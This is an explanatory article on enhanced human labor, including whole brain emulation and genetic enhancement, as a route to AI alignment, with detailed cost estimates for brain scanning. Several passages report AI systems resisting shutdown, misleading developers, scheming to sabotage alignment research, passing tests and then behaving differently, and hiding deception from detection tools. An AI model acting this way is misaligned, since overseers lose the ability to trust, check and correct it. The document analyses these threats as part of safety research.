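# Enhanced human labor as a step toward safe AI: brain emulation, timelines, motivations and the case for a pause

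## What enhanced human labor is and why it is proposed

Enhanced human labor is cognitive work by people whose abilities far exceed anyone's today. No such people exist yet, but some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophe, want them to work out how to make superintelligent AI safe before anyone builds it. Their abilities might come from altered genes or brain implants. They might also be copies of human minds running on computers, which whole brain emulation (WBE) would produce if it worked.

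The best-known supporters of the idea are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* says in a footnote that both believe "humanity should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability". They would rather people first enhanced themselves, for instance by uploading, and then worked on alignment once they were smarter.

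"Technical alignment" here means work on the alignment problem, which is roughly the problem of building AI more capable than humans without losing control of it. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats it as a conflict between two goals, because pursuing the first endangers the second. The first is access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task. Such systems might cure diseases or transform science. The second is safety, by which he means avoiding a "loss of control". Power is useful for almost any purpose, so AI agents with different aims could all have reason to resist shutdown, mislead their developers and gather resources without permission. If enough of them did so and nobody stopped them, AI systems would become the dominant actors on the planet, and humans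 would be powerless or dead.

Enhanced people could do the research that makes superintelligence safe to build. They could also supply some of its benefits themselves, in which case nobody would need to build superintelligent agents. Carlsmith lists emulations, brain-computer interfaces and biological changes among the other ways to get these benefits, though he expects they may be slower or more expensive. MIRI's leaders have the research role in mind, and most of the debate concerns it.

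### Where it fits in a plan for AI safety

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (March 2025), Carlsmith describes a framework that helps clarify what the proposal would have to achieve. He represents AI capability as a single line, which he admits is a large simplification. Each developer has a capability frontier on that line, the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which extends to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The goal is to keep the frontier within the safety range.

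Three things determine whether a civilization manages that. Safety progress widens the range, for example through better control over what AI systems are motivated to do. Developers use risk evaluation, including tests for dangerous capabilities and forecasts of what the next system will be able to do, to locate the frontier and the edge of the range. Capability restraint holds the frontier back when it is about to cross that edge, through a company's own caution, limits on computing power or agreements between states. One careful company isn't enough, because many developers are at work. Others may be less cautious or worse at judging the risk, and any developer that fears the others has a reason to hurry.

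All of this takes labor, above all thinking. Today that labor comes from ordinary humans and current AI systems. More advanced AI and enhanced humans might also provide it in the future. Enhanced humans could in principle contribute to any of the three factors, for example as better forecasters or treaty negotiators, but MIRI's leaders want them mainly for safety progress.

Carlsmith uses the term "waystation" for an intermediate milestone, a state short of safe superintelligence that makes the rest of the way easier. Enhanced human labor is one. Another is a pause, meaning an enforced worldwide halt to the development of more capable frontier AI. He reads MIRI's strategy as a pause followed by enhancement. He says a good milestone should make it clear why the path gets much easier from there. Enhanced human labor meets that standard only if greater ability leads to better alignment research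 and nobody else builds dangerous AI while the enhanced people are being born, trained or scanned.

The main alternative to enhanced human labor is the automated alignment researcher, an AI system short of superintelligence that people trust to do research on making stronger AI safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, describes this as a leading proposal, but warns that it could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. Carlsmith is more hopeful about automation in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* and gives it most of his attention, treating enhanced human labor as closer to a fallback. He argues that alignment may be too hard for unaided humans, and even for AI researchers as good as the best humans. Enhanced people would then be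 an alternative to giving up on superintelligence, and an attractive one because they might have human values by default.

### Three families of enhancement

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is the technology of copying a particular brain's working structure into a computer so that the copy thinks and acts as the person would. The running program is called an emulation.

Biological change covers any method that alters the brain as living tissue. The most developed case is for reprogenetics, which *New cause area* (TsviBT, 2026) defines as biotechnology that lets parents make genomic choices on behalf of their future children. Scientists might also edit genes in adults' brain cells. TsviBT, a writer who argues for this work, has an unusually demanding target. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an earlier survey of the options, calls for many people seven standard deviations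 above the human average in cognitive ability. On a normal curve, that is about one person in a trillion, so chance alone has probably never produced one.

The third family, brain-computer interfaces, uses electrodes to read signals from neurons or write signals into them. Carlsmith points out that the ability to operate external devices is not what limits the quality of human thinking, so controlling a machine by thought would probably help little here. TsviBT sees more promise in using electrodes to connect distant regions of one brain, or two people's brains, but leaves open how much either would help with hard conceptual problems.

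These are small fields. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), the fullest recent survey of the technology, estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the aims of brain emulation. Human enhancement more broadly has some funding. In April 2026, *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (TsviBT, 2026) invited scientists with relevant projects to get in touch about funding.

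WBE differs from the other two families because an emulation would be software. Someone who has spent fifteen years becoming a good alignment researcher could be scanned and then copied a thousand times, as fast as anyone could supply the computers. A genetically enhanced child would have to grow up and learn the field first, and would still be only one researcher. Emulations might also run faster than a biological brain, although this depends heavily on hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, puts the ceiling at about five times normal speed. TsviBT adds that researchers could inspect every internal state of an emulation, repeat a train of thought exactly, or change one component and compare the results. Carlsmith knows of no other form of enhanced human labor that escapes biological limits on speed and scale.

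Calling this enhancement is odd, though, because a perfect copy of an ordinary researcher is still an ordinary researcher. The copies can do more work in a given month, but it is not obvious that a thousand copies of one person, with the same training and blind spots, would have an idea that had escaped the original. Making an emulation smarter would also require discovering which changes to the copied brain improve its thinking, and every such change could alter what the person cares about.

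### What it takes to copy a brain

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. Each one receives signals from other neurons and typically fires a brief electrical pulse when the combined input is strong enough. Neurons pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses, which differ in kind and strength. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, 170 trillion synapses. Much of what makes one person different from another, including their memories, presumably lies in which neurons connect to which and how strongly.

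A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, scientists chemically fix a brain after death, cut it into sections that may be only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. Current methods therefore destroy the brain they map. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. There are several for the roundworm *C. elegans*, and in October 2024 a consortium finished one for the brain of an adult fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre.

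A connectome alone is not enough to emulate a brain. It resembles a circuit diagram with most of the component values missing, because electron microscopy captures very little of the chemistry that determines how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a neuron fires. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore divide the task into three capabilities: recording what living neurons do, mapping how they connect, and building a model that runs and can exchange signals with a real or virtual body. The model also needs the brain's update rules, which govern how neurons and synapses change over minutes to weeks. Without them, an emulation could react for a short while but could not learn.

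### Emulation and simulation

The usual distinction between simulating a brain and emulating one comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap that established the field's vocabulary. Zanichelli and colleagues adopt its framework. In this framework, a simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but doesn't necessarily reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

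*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on a start-up's claim to have copied an insect, uses old video games as an example of emulation. A laptop can run a game written for the Nintendo 64, a 1990s console, because an emulator program recreates the logic of the console's processor, memory and graphics hardware. The game then does what it would have done on the original machine, even in situations the emulator's programmers never tried. A weather model, by contrast, is a simulation. It predicts next week's temperature fairly well, but it is coarser than the real atmosphere, and its forecasts fail when they look far enough ahead.

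The comparison with a console makes brain emulation look somewhat easier than it is. Engineers designed the console, and its digital logic can be reproduced exactly, but nobody has a specification for the brain or knows how detailed the copy must be. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes a brain's state in terms of ion concentrations, receptor densities and the chemical tags that switch proteins on and off, among other things. Some of that can surely be left out, but which parts is an empirical question, and the phrase "chosen level of detail" in the definition leaves it open. A model can therefore qualify as an emulation and still be a poor one. Zanichelli and colleagues state explicitly that faithfulness is a separate, quantitative matter.

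They also give an example closer to the human case. A language model trained on a person's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas a true emulation would recall the event or report that it could not. A diary contains far too little information to determine what the writer's brain is like. This matters for AI safety because an emulated researcher would face situations the original never met, including learning that several copies of them exist. A close match with the person's past behavior is weak evidence of what the copy would do in those situations.

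### When a copy counts as human

Carlsmith classes brain emulations as enhanced human labor, even though they run on computers, because a sufficiently good copy inherits the original's motivations. If the copying process is too crude to preserve those motivations, he counts the result as AI labor, even if the copy remembers the person's childhood and can do the person's job.

The rule is sensible, but it makes "emulations have human motivations" true by definition. The claim therefore offers no reassurance about any particular program, because it is still uncertain whether that program qualifies as an emulation. Carlsmith sets no threshold and offers no test. A test would have to measure motivational fidelity, or how closely an emulated or enhanced person keeps the values and drives of the original. Carlsmith notes that emulations must also retain their human-like motivations over time. A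 copy could start with exactly the right values and lose them over a year of running on slightly wrong update rules.

Biological enhancement and brain-computer interfaces start with a living human brain, so the presumption that human motivations survive is stronger there, though it can still fail. Carlsmith thinks an intervention that warped a person's values too much would become much less useful. The technical literature on emulation is little help with these questions. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave personality preservation out of their survey, although it is probably the property that matters most for the safety proposal.

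### What the proposal depends on

It is unclear whether such people could exist in time. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away". *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a similar estimate, but its author thinks artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, will probably arrive within five to ten years. Evidence about this gap comes from engineering estimates of the cost of scanning and running a brain, experiments on small animals, and surveys of experts. For the other two families, the evidence comes from genetics and trials of implanted devices.

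It is harder to investigate whether emulated people would keep human motivations, because no emulated person exists to study. The closest thing to data comes from patients whose brains have changed through injury, surgery or drugs. The rest is argument about what partial copies would be like and what people do when they gain a great deal of power.

Whether AI development would have to stop in the meantime depends partly on timelines, but also on how long a pause could hold and whether brain emulation research would itself speed up dangerous AI. AI could possibly be used to develop whole brain emulation quickly, but Carlsmith expects that most versions of that plan would still need significant restraint.

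## The argument for relying on enhanced people rather than AI

Supporters of enhanced human labor seldom lay their argument out in order, but it comes to four premises:

1. Today's researchers may be unable to solve the alignment problem, at least in the time they have.
2. Substantially more capable minds could solve it.
3. An AI capable enough to solve it would itself have motives that nobody yet knows how to set or check, so relying on one assumes much of the solution.
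4. Enhanced humans would start with human values.

If all four hold, it makes sense to produce smarter people before smarter machines and leave alignment to them.

### Who has made the argument

Around 2011 Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon, then researchers at the organisation now called MIRI, were already discussing brain emulations as a platform for building safe AI. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons why emulation might be the safer technology to have first: people would understand better what emulations could do, emulations would inherit human motives, and the change might come more slowly. But superintelligent AI would still arrive later, so there would be two dangerous transitions where there might have been one. Bostrom thought emulation would probably make the AI transition safer, but he was unsure whether it would reduce the total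 risk.

MIRI's leaders reached their version of the argument after their own research disappointed them. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. By the end of 2024, MIRI was telling supporters that alignment progress had been far too slow to prevent disaster (MIRI 2024). Soares also has a practical reason for preferring enhancement, given in a footnote to the January 2024 update. He argues that regulators would find it hard to judge when it was safe to resume work on more capable AI, whereas emulation and cognitive enhancement carry far lower risks and have a much clearer standard for success.

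That update gave uploading as its example of enhancement, but Yudkowsky and Soares have since put more weight on biology. They make their fullest case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an essay on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The site also has *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal to biotech researchers, founders and investors. This change strengthens the fourth premise, because a person with altered genes does not have to survive being copied into a computer.

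In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Carlsmith supports careful work on enhancement as a fallback, but thinks it unwise to bank on.

### Why today's researchers might fail and smarter ones succeed

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers' belief that they have solved alignment is poor evidence that they have, although the two don't think alignment is impossible. They compare the field to alchemy. Nuclear physics does allow lead to be turned into gold, and knowing how to do it ought to feel quite different from merely thinking one knows, yet alchemists fooled themselves for centuries. In most sciences, experiments eventually expose such errors and the scientist lives to try again. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave nobody to try again, so the first attempt to align one has to work.

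One reader of MIRI's January 2024 update did not accept that MIRI's failures are evidence about human limits. The reader replied that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. The reader compared the field to physics in the late nineteenth century. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, and Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never took the last step, which Einstein later took. On this view, the field needs people who think differently from one another, but they don't have to be enhanced.

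The reader is right that twenty failed attempts are weak evidence that no unenhanced human could succeed. They are better evidence that nobody should count on a solution within a few years, which is enough for the first premise if superintelligence is close. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. According to the update, MIRI turned to alignment around 2003, so the field had already had twice that long to work on the problem.

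Yudkowsky and Soares also use Einstein as an example, but to illustrate what extra intelligence might add. He worked out general relativity from very slight evidence, long before satellite clocks could have provided strong evidence for it. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalizing, and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. Such people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would not be systematically overconfident in a new field.

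This is mostly a hope about judgment, and judgment may not improve as much as raw ability. Einstein spent his last decades working unsuccessfully on a unified field theory. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that scientists cling to pet theories, but treat this as a human failing that better minds could outgrow. They may be right. But a program that selected people for test scores could produce researchers who are much better at constructing arguments and only slightly better at noticing which arguments are wrong. The second premise therefore depends on which abilities the enhancement improves.

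The argument also depends on having enough time. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a large number of enhanced researchers working for years or decades, and they say such people could not win a six-year race against the AI industry. They also don't expect enhanced people to compete with superintelligence directly. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another essay on their site, points out that an AI could match whatever an augmented human did, thousands of times faster and on far more machines. The enhanced people only need to be good enough to design a safe successor.

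### The same job done by an AI

An automated alignment researcher would have to do the same work, and most of the AI safety field is more interested in building one. Carlsmith calls it an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a phrase he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. He argues that if ordinary humans could build a safe superintelligence without advanced help, they could also build a safe AI researcher, because a weaker system should be no harder to make safe than a stronger one. They would then have a fast assistant for the remaining work, and its help might let them succeed even if they could never have solved the whole problem alone.

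Companies are spending enormous sums to make AI systems capable of research, so that ability comes more or less by itself, and the hard part is giving the systems the right values. Enhanced humans would have those values from the start, but raising their ability enough is difficult. Carlsmith accepts that relying on AI plausibly requires at least some success in giving AI systems human-like values.

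MIRI's leaders think this requirement makes the AI route unworkable. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would have to be smart enough to be dangerous. Developers also have no correct answers to train it on and no reliable way to check its proposals. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* adds that AI systems will be able to speed up capability research, meaning work on making AI more powerful, long before they can help with alignment. By the time they could help, they might not want to. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans who understand this do not volunteer to have their other desires bred out of them.

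Carlsmith disagrees mainly about how well people can check alignment research done by AI. He thinks much of this research is ordinary science, with experiments that either replicate or don't, and that people have a good record of judging that kind of work. He is more worried about conceptual research, where the only test is to think hard about whether an argument is right. He would automate the experimental research first, do a great deal of it, and use the results to learn how far AI systems can be trusted with the conceptual research. An AI that was scheming (deliberately working against its developers to gain power) could sabotage this plan or hold back its best ideas. In April 2025, he thought the models of the time were probably not scheming.

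Relying on enhanced people removes most or all of the worry about scheming, but it doesn't make conceptual work any easier to check. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the effective altruism movement spent ten years unable to decide whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, though both were honest and human. Yudkowsky meant this as a warning about taking advice from AI, but it applies to enhanced humans too. If ordinary people could not settle a dispute between two honest experts of roughly their own ability, they would have a harder time with two experts far above it, and governments would have to decide whom to believe by judging their character. Yudkowsky and Soares expect modestly smarter humans to remain comprehensible to the rest of us, which would help.

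AI has the advantage of speed, at least over biological humans. How much that matters depends on how long the world can hold back AI development. Carlsmith says in a footnote that with extreme restraint, it would probably make sense to go as far as possible with the labor people trust most. For a while, that would plausibly be human labor, perhaps enhanced. So his views and those of MIRI's leaders are closer than they first appear. He ranks automation higher largely because he doubts anyone can arrange a long enough delay. MIRI's leaders share that doubt but think the AI route is worse.

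The two routes can also be combined. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith lists helping to develop enhanced human labor among the uses of AI systems short of superintelligence. An advantage, in his view, is that an AI working on brain scanning or genetics has less need to engage with human psychology, game theory and computer security than one working on alignment. But he adds that developers would have to remove a great deal from the usual internet training text before such a system was truly ignorant of those subjects.

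### Why enhanced people would succeed where a trusted AI had failed

Carlsmith raises a problem with his own fallback of relying on enhanced human labor. Anyone who thinks even a trustworthy AI that does research as well as the best humans could not solve alignment needs to explain why enhanced humans would do better.

Whether enhanced people would do better than AI depends on how the AI route failed. If nobody managed to build an AI researcher they could trust, enhanced people have a clear advantage, because others could trust them. Even unenhanced emulations of today's best researchers would then be worth having.

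But suppose developers did build trustworthy AI researchers, ran them in huge numbers, and still made no progress. Emulating a good alignment researcher would then add nothing, because the world would already have more labor of that quality than it could use. Only people much more capable than today's best researchers could make a difference, and they would have to be better in some way that the AI researchers could not match by designing slightly more capable successors and checking each one. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this is why they ask for people beyond Einstein. That reply is consistent, but it makes the program much harder, and Carlsmith thinks it is far from clear that any amount of enhanced human labor would be enough in such a world.

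### Smarter people could also build dangerous AI sooner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, expects enhanced people to do better research on both alignment and capabilities, which would leave the world in much the same position as before. Very able people already work at the AI companies, and neither genetic enhancement nor brain emulation would stop someone from joining them.

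*HIA and X-risk part 1* (TsviBT, 2025) gives the most developed reply. It argues that more good ideas should help AI safety more than AI capability. ("HIA" is human intelligence amplification.) Researchers can make AI more powerful by trial and error, but they may get only one attempt at making superintelligence safe, so they have to understand that problem in advance. TsviBT compares this to surgery, where anyone with a knife can cut a patient but helping the patient takes knowledge of where to cut and what to do next.

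The asymmetry seems real, but it only concerns how much an additional idea is worth in each field. The balance also depends on how many enhanced people enter each field, and capability research has most of the money. If nine in ten joined AI companies, safety research could gain more per person and still fall further behind.

TsviBT gives three other replies that affect the numbers. Smarter researchers might more easily see that what they were building could kill them, just as someone who understands exponential growth is alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic. If most of the people who were clearly the world's most capable said that superintelligence must not be built, others would find it harder to keep building it. And a world in which millions of geniuses were already curing diseases would have less reason to gamble on AI. These guesses are plausible but have little evidence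 behind them. TsviBT concedes that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but thinks this is harder when the danger is vivid and close.

A shorter argument uses Bostrom's "reversal test". Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were the best one, so raising it probably helps. TsviBT admits this isn't a proof. The argument also assumes that lowering intelligence wouldn't reduce the risk. Someone who agrees with Byrnes might well say that a slightly less intelligent species would have built AI more slowly and been safer for it. In a companion essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT collects the reasons for thinking that enhancement might increase the risk and asks readers which they find most worrying.

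It also matters who gets enhanced. TsviBT wants the technology to be widely available, so that the majority who don't want superintelligence can restrain the minority who do. Yudkowsky and Soares describe something closer to a selected team of visibly altruistic people, enhanced slowly, in an institution with well-designed incentives. Such a team answers Byrnes's objection better, since its members would have been chosen to work on safety. But it would also limit enhanced abilities to very few people, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people could reasonably fear a power grab. In any case, they would stop the AI race first. If the halt held, it would remove most of Byrnes's objection, because companies could no longer hire enhanced people to build frontier systems, though it would be harder to stop those people from thinking about how to build them.

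### Whether AI is easier to inspect than a person

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the sceptical 2026 memo, disputes that enhanced humans have an advantage over AI because they start with human values, the fourth premise. It argues that researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have put far more effort into designing and testing it. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith similarly suggests that good motives could in many respects turn out to be easier to produce in an AI than in an emulation, because people actively shape the motivations of AI systems. He also notes that even nice humans are not especially corrigible, meaning willing to let those in charge correct them or shut them down.

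The memo is clearly right that researchers have more access to the inner workings of an AI than to those of a biological person. Nobody can read the state of every neuron in a living person, or return that person to an earlier state and ask the same question again. Both would be possible with an emulation, so AI's advantage over emulations has to be that people understand its inner workings better and have had more practice at changing them.

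Yudkowsky and Soares think that the motives of AI, even AI trained to sound human, differ enormously from those of people, and that AI minds are correspondingly hard to understand. Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of AI models, might make them easier to understand. But *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* predicts that such research will probably expose flaws in a system's design before it shows that the system has the wrong goals.

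Being able to change a mind easily also carries a risk. Suppose a tool detects that a model is lying, and its developers retrain the model until the tool stops detecting lies. They may have made the model honest, or they may only have hidden the problem. Carlsmith takes the second possibility seriously but doesn't assume that it always happens. He says much depends on whether developers train the model against the tool or reserve the tool for checking the result.

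Researchers can also learn about an AI without looking inside it, by watching how it behaves on work they can check and using that to predict how it will behave on work they can't. Carlsmith thinks this can be extremely powerful as long as the AI isn't scheming. A scheming AI could behave well in the tests and differently afterwards. Emulations might not be easier to assess. Researchers could rerun an emulated person as often as they liked, but a person who knew that would have good reason to suspect a test.

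## Engineering estimates of building and running a human emulation

Nobody has built a human emulation, so every estimate of what one would require takes something researchers can measure, such as how fast a microscope images tissue, and scales it up to the size of a human brain. The multiplication is easy to check, but it is harder to know whether the researchers measured the right thing or what they left out.

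### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom made the first systematic attempt to estimate what an emulation would require in 2008, after a workshop in Oxford the year before. Nobody knew how detailed a working emulation had to be, so they defined a series of levels of detail and estimated the computing resources each would need. At one level, a neuron is a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires. Finer levels add the electrical state of its membrane, then the concentrations of chemicals such as neurotransmitters, and eventually the behavior of molecules. Workshop participants tended to think that a network of firing units would be enough, perhaps with membrane states and some chemistry added.

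The computing power an emulation needs depends heavily on the level of detail it simulates. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the roadmap's estimates for a human brain ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. El Capitan, a supercomputer that came into use in 2024, performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸, which is more than a thousand times the lowest estimate but less than a hundred-billionth of the highest. Faster computers have not narrowed the range, because it reflects ignorance about brains.

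The roadmap projected that computers would be able to run a human-sized network of simple firing units by about 2019, which was roughly right. By 2024 a team at Fudan University in China had simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Because the team had no wiring diagram, it extrapolated the connections from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, according to *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, the project lead of the 2025 brain emulation survey. The team also gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the number in a human brain. The model contains nothing that the researcher had learned.

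### Scanning

A scan that shows every synapse needs a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres. The thinnest axons, the fibres along which neurons send signals, are about 50 nanometres wide, and an ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 200 nanometres. Electron microscopes have more than enough resolution, but they are slow. The fastest split their beam into 91 that scan in parallel. Averaged over a year, including downtime and sample changes, such a machine scans 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second.

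At 10 nanometres per voxel, a cubic millimetre of brain contains 10¹⁵ voxels, so a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷. One microscope working at the higher rate would need about 80 years. Zanichelli and colleagues express this as twenty machines working for four years. Their figure is a projection, and no mouse connectome exists, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the sceptical 2026 memo, treats it as the record of a completed scan.

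A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, which gives roughly 190,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite a separate estimate of 30,000 electron microscopes running for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years, so the order of magnitude is probably right.

The cost is less certain. Each machine costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and about as much again to maintain over its life of three to five years. Those prices imply a total of anywhere from about $40 billion, if the cheapest machines last five years each, to more than $1 trillion, if the most expensive ones last three. The memo's estimate of roughly $100 billion is towards the low end of that range.

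Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that a light microscope can resolve its fine structure. Technicians embed a piece of preserved brain in a gel similar to the absorbent filling of a diaper, then add water. The gel swells to 16 to 24 times its original width and stretches the tissue with it, separating structures that were too close together to distinguish. Fluorescent antibodies can also label particular proteins, including the types of receptor at a synapse, which electron microscopy mostly doesn't show. One imaging pass can cover four to six proteins, and repeated staining can raise that to about twenty, but each extra round adds time and money.

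The most advanced version, LICONN, imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. A microscope running at this rate all year would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres, so a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, far longer than with electron microscopy. But LICONN used a standard laboratory microscope. Another design, ExA-SPIM, collects voxels 56 times faster, though not yet at a resolution that would show every connection. Dividing 900,000 by 56 gives the memo's figure of about 16,000 microscope-years, which would cost perhaps $4 billion at current prices.

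This estimate makes a human scan look affordable, but it is for an instrument that nobody has built. Both speeds were measured. The estimate also assumes that one machine could combine the speed of the first design with the sharpness of the second, which is a guess, though not an unreasonable one.

Scanning would also take a great deal of laboratory work. The memo's scenario involves cutting the brain into 1.2 million one-cubic-millimetre blocks. Each would take four or five days to process and image, including about two hours of a technician's time, so a one-year scan would need 1,000 to 2,000 people. These details come from appendices that the author produced with the AI model Claude, and they contain at least one error. A one-millimetre block that swells to sixteen times its width is 1.6 centimetres wide, but the appendix gives 16 centimetres and so allows a thousand times too much space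 for the gel.

Less destructive methods are much further away. MRI scanners resolve about 100 micrometres, which is thousands of times too coarse. Two-photon microscopes can see individual cells in living tissue, but only to a depth of about a millimetre. X-rays have resolved single synapses in preserved tissue without slicing it, but only in samples tens of micrometres across, and at a rate that would take millions of years for a human brain. Scanning still destroys the brain, so a team that later found it should have stained for one more protein could not scan that person again.

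A compressed scan of a human brain would be expensive to store, but within reach of the largest technology companies. At two bytes per voxel, the uncompressed scan would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). All the world's storage devices together held about 16 zettabytes in 2025. (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give half that size for the scan on the survey's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, presumably because they count one byte per voxel.) Existing software can compress such images 128-fold without spoiling later analysis, which would reduce the scan to about 20 exabytes. The wiring diagram, at around 100 bits per synapse, would take up about two petabytes, a ten-thousandth of the size of the compressed scan.

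### Tracing the wiring

Tracing a neuron from one image to the next leaves many chances for error, because a millimetre of axon passes through 50,000 slices if each slice is 20 nanometres thick. The tracing software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and one mistake can misplace thousands of synapses.

In the largest sample of human cortex imaged so far, expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours correcting such mistakes in each neuron. They had finished 104 of about 16,000 cells when the data were first released. At that rate, checking a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for 150 million people.

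PATHFINDER, released by Google Research in 2025, is the main reason to think this burden will shrink. One part of the system generates many ways of joining fragments. Another, trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, tests whether each result has a shape that a real neuron could have. Its developers reported that a proofreader using it can get through 84 times as much tissue, but they tested it on high-quality images, and Zanichelli and colleagues caution that it still needs to be validated on other data.

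Schons gives the new rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If these are hours of human work, as the 84-fold comparison suggests, a mouse brain would need about 7.5 million hours, which would cost $75 million at the $10 an hour that outsourced proofreaders cost. A human brain would still need about 18 billion hours and cost $180 billion. PATHFINDER may be nearly good enough for a mouse, but a human connectome would need another improvement at least as large.

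E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organization, is trying to make tracing easier. Its researchers use viruses to deliver genes that make each neuron produce a random combination of marker proteins. Antibodies then reveal the combination as a color barcode. If the software loses an axon at a damaged slice, it can look for the same barcode on the other side. With 25 markers, each present or absent, there are about 33 million possible barcodes. That is far fewer than the neurons in a human brain, but two neurons with the same barcode are rarely close enough to be confused. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that only about 10 million of 80 billion neurons would have the same barcode as a neuron they synapse with.

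The difficulty is delivery, since one of the better viruses for the purpose reaches only 5 to 20 percent of the brain's cells after injection into the blood. Neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so using this method on a particular alignment researcher would require doctors to infect almost every neuron in the researcher's brain some time before the scan. This is acceptable in a mouse, but it would be an extraordinary thing to ask of a volunteer, even one who had agreed to the scan.

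### What a connectome would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, estimated the cost and time of mapping a whole mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, with twenty electron microscopes running for about five years. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project might take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million, using expansion microscopy, PATHFINDER and protein barcodes.

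Nearly all of the difference comes from proofreading. The Wellcome figure works out at $100–300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. That was reasonable when a single large cortical neuron took about 40 hours to check, and if software removes most of those hours, it also removes most of the cost. But a total of $100 million leaves only about $1.40 per neuron for everything, including the microscopes. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that later ones would cost tens of millions because they could reuse the equipment. The higher estimate seems safer, but even that assumes proofreading becomes almost entirely automatic.

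For a human connectome, Schons simply multiplies by a thousand, which gives about $100 billion for the first and tens of billions for each later one. He also guesses that the first complete human emulation, including the model, would cost tens of billions, and says the true cost could easily be ten times higher. The two guesses are consistent only if scanning gets considerably cheaper in the meantime.

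Schons's figures also don't cover the kind of emulation the safety proposal requires. He expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first human emulation would probably be generic, with no particular person's memories or personality. It could be very valuable to medicine, but it would not be a trusted alignment researcher. People deciding whether to rely on it would have no original person whose past behavior they could examine.

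### How neurons work and how they change

The program that runs a connectome needs both fast and slow rules for how neurons behave, and scientists understand the fast ones much better.

The fast rules govern signalling. When a signal reaches a neuron, charged atoms move through channels in its membrane and change its voltage within milliseconds. Modelers still use the equations for this process that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 after experiments on the squid's giant axon. The memo's author thinks this part of the problem is probably tractable.

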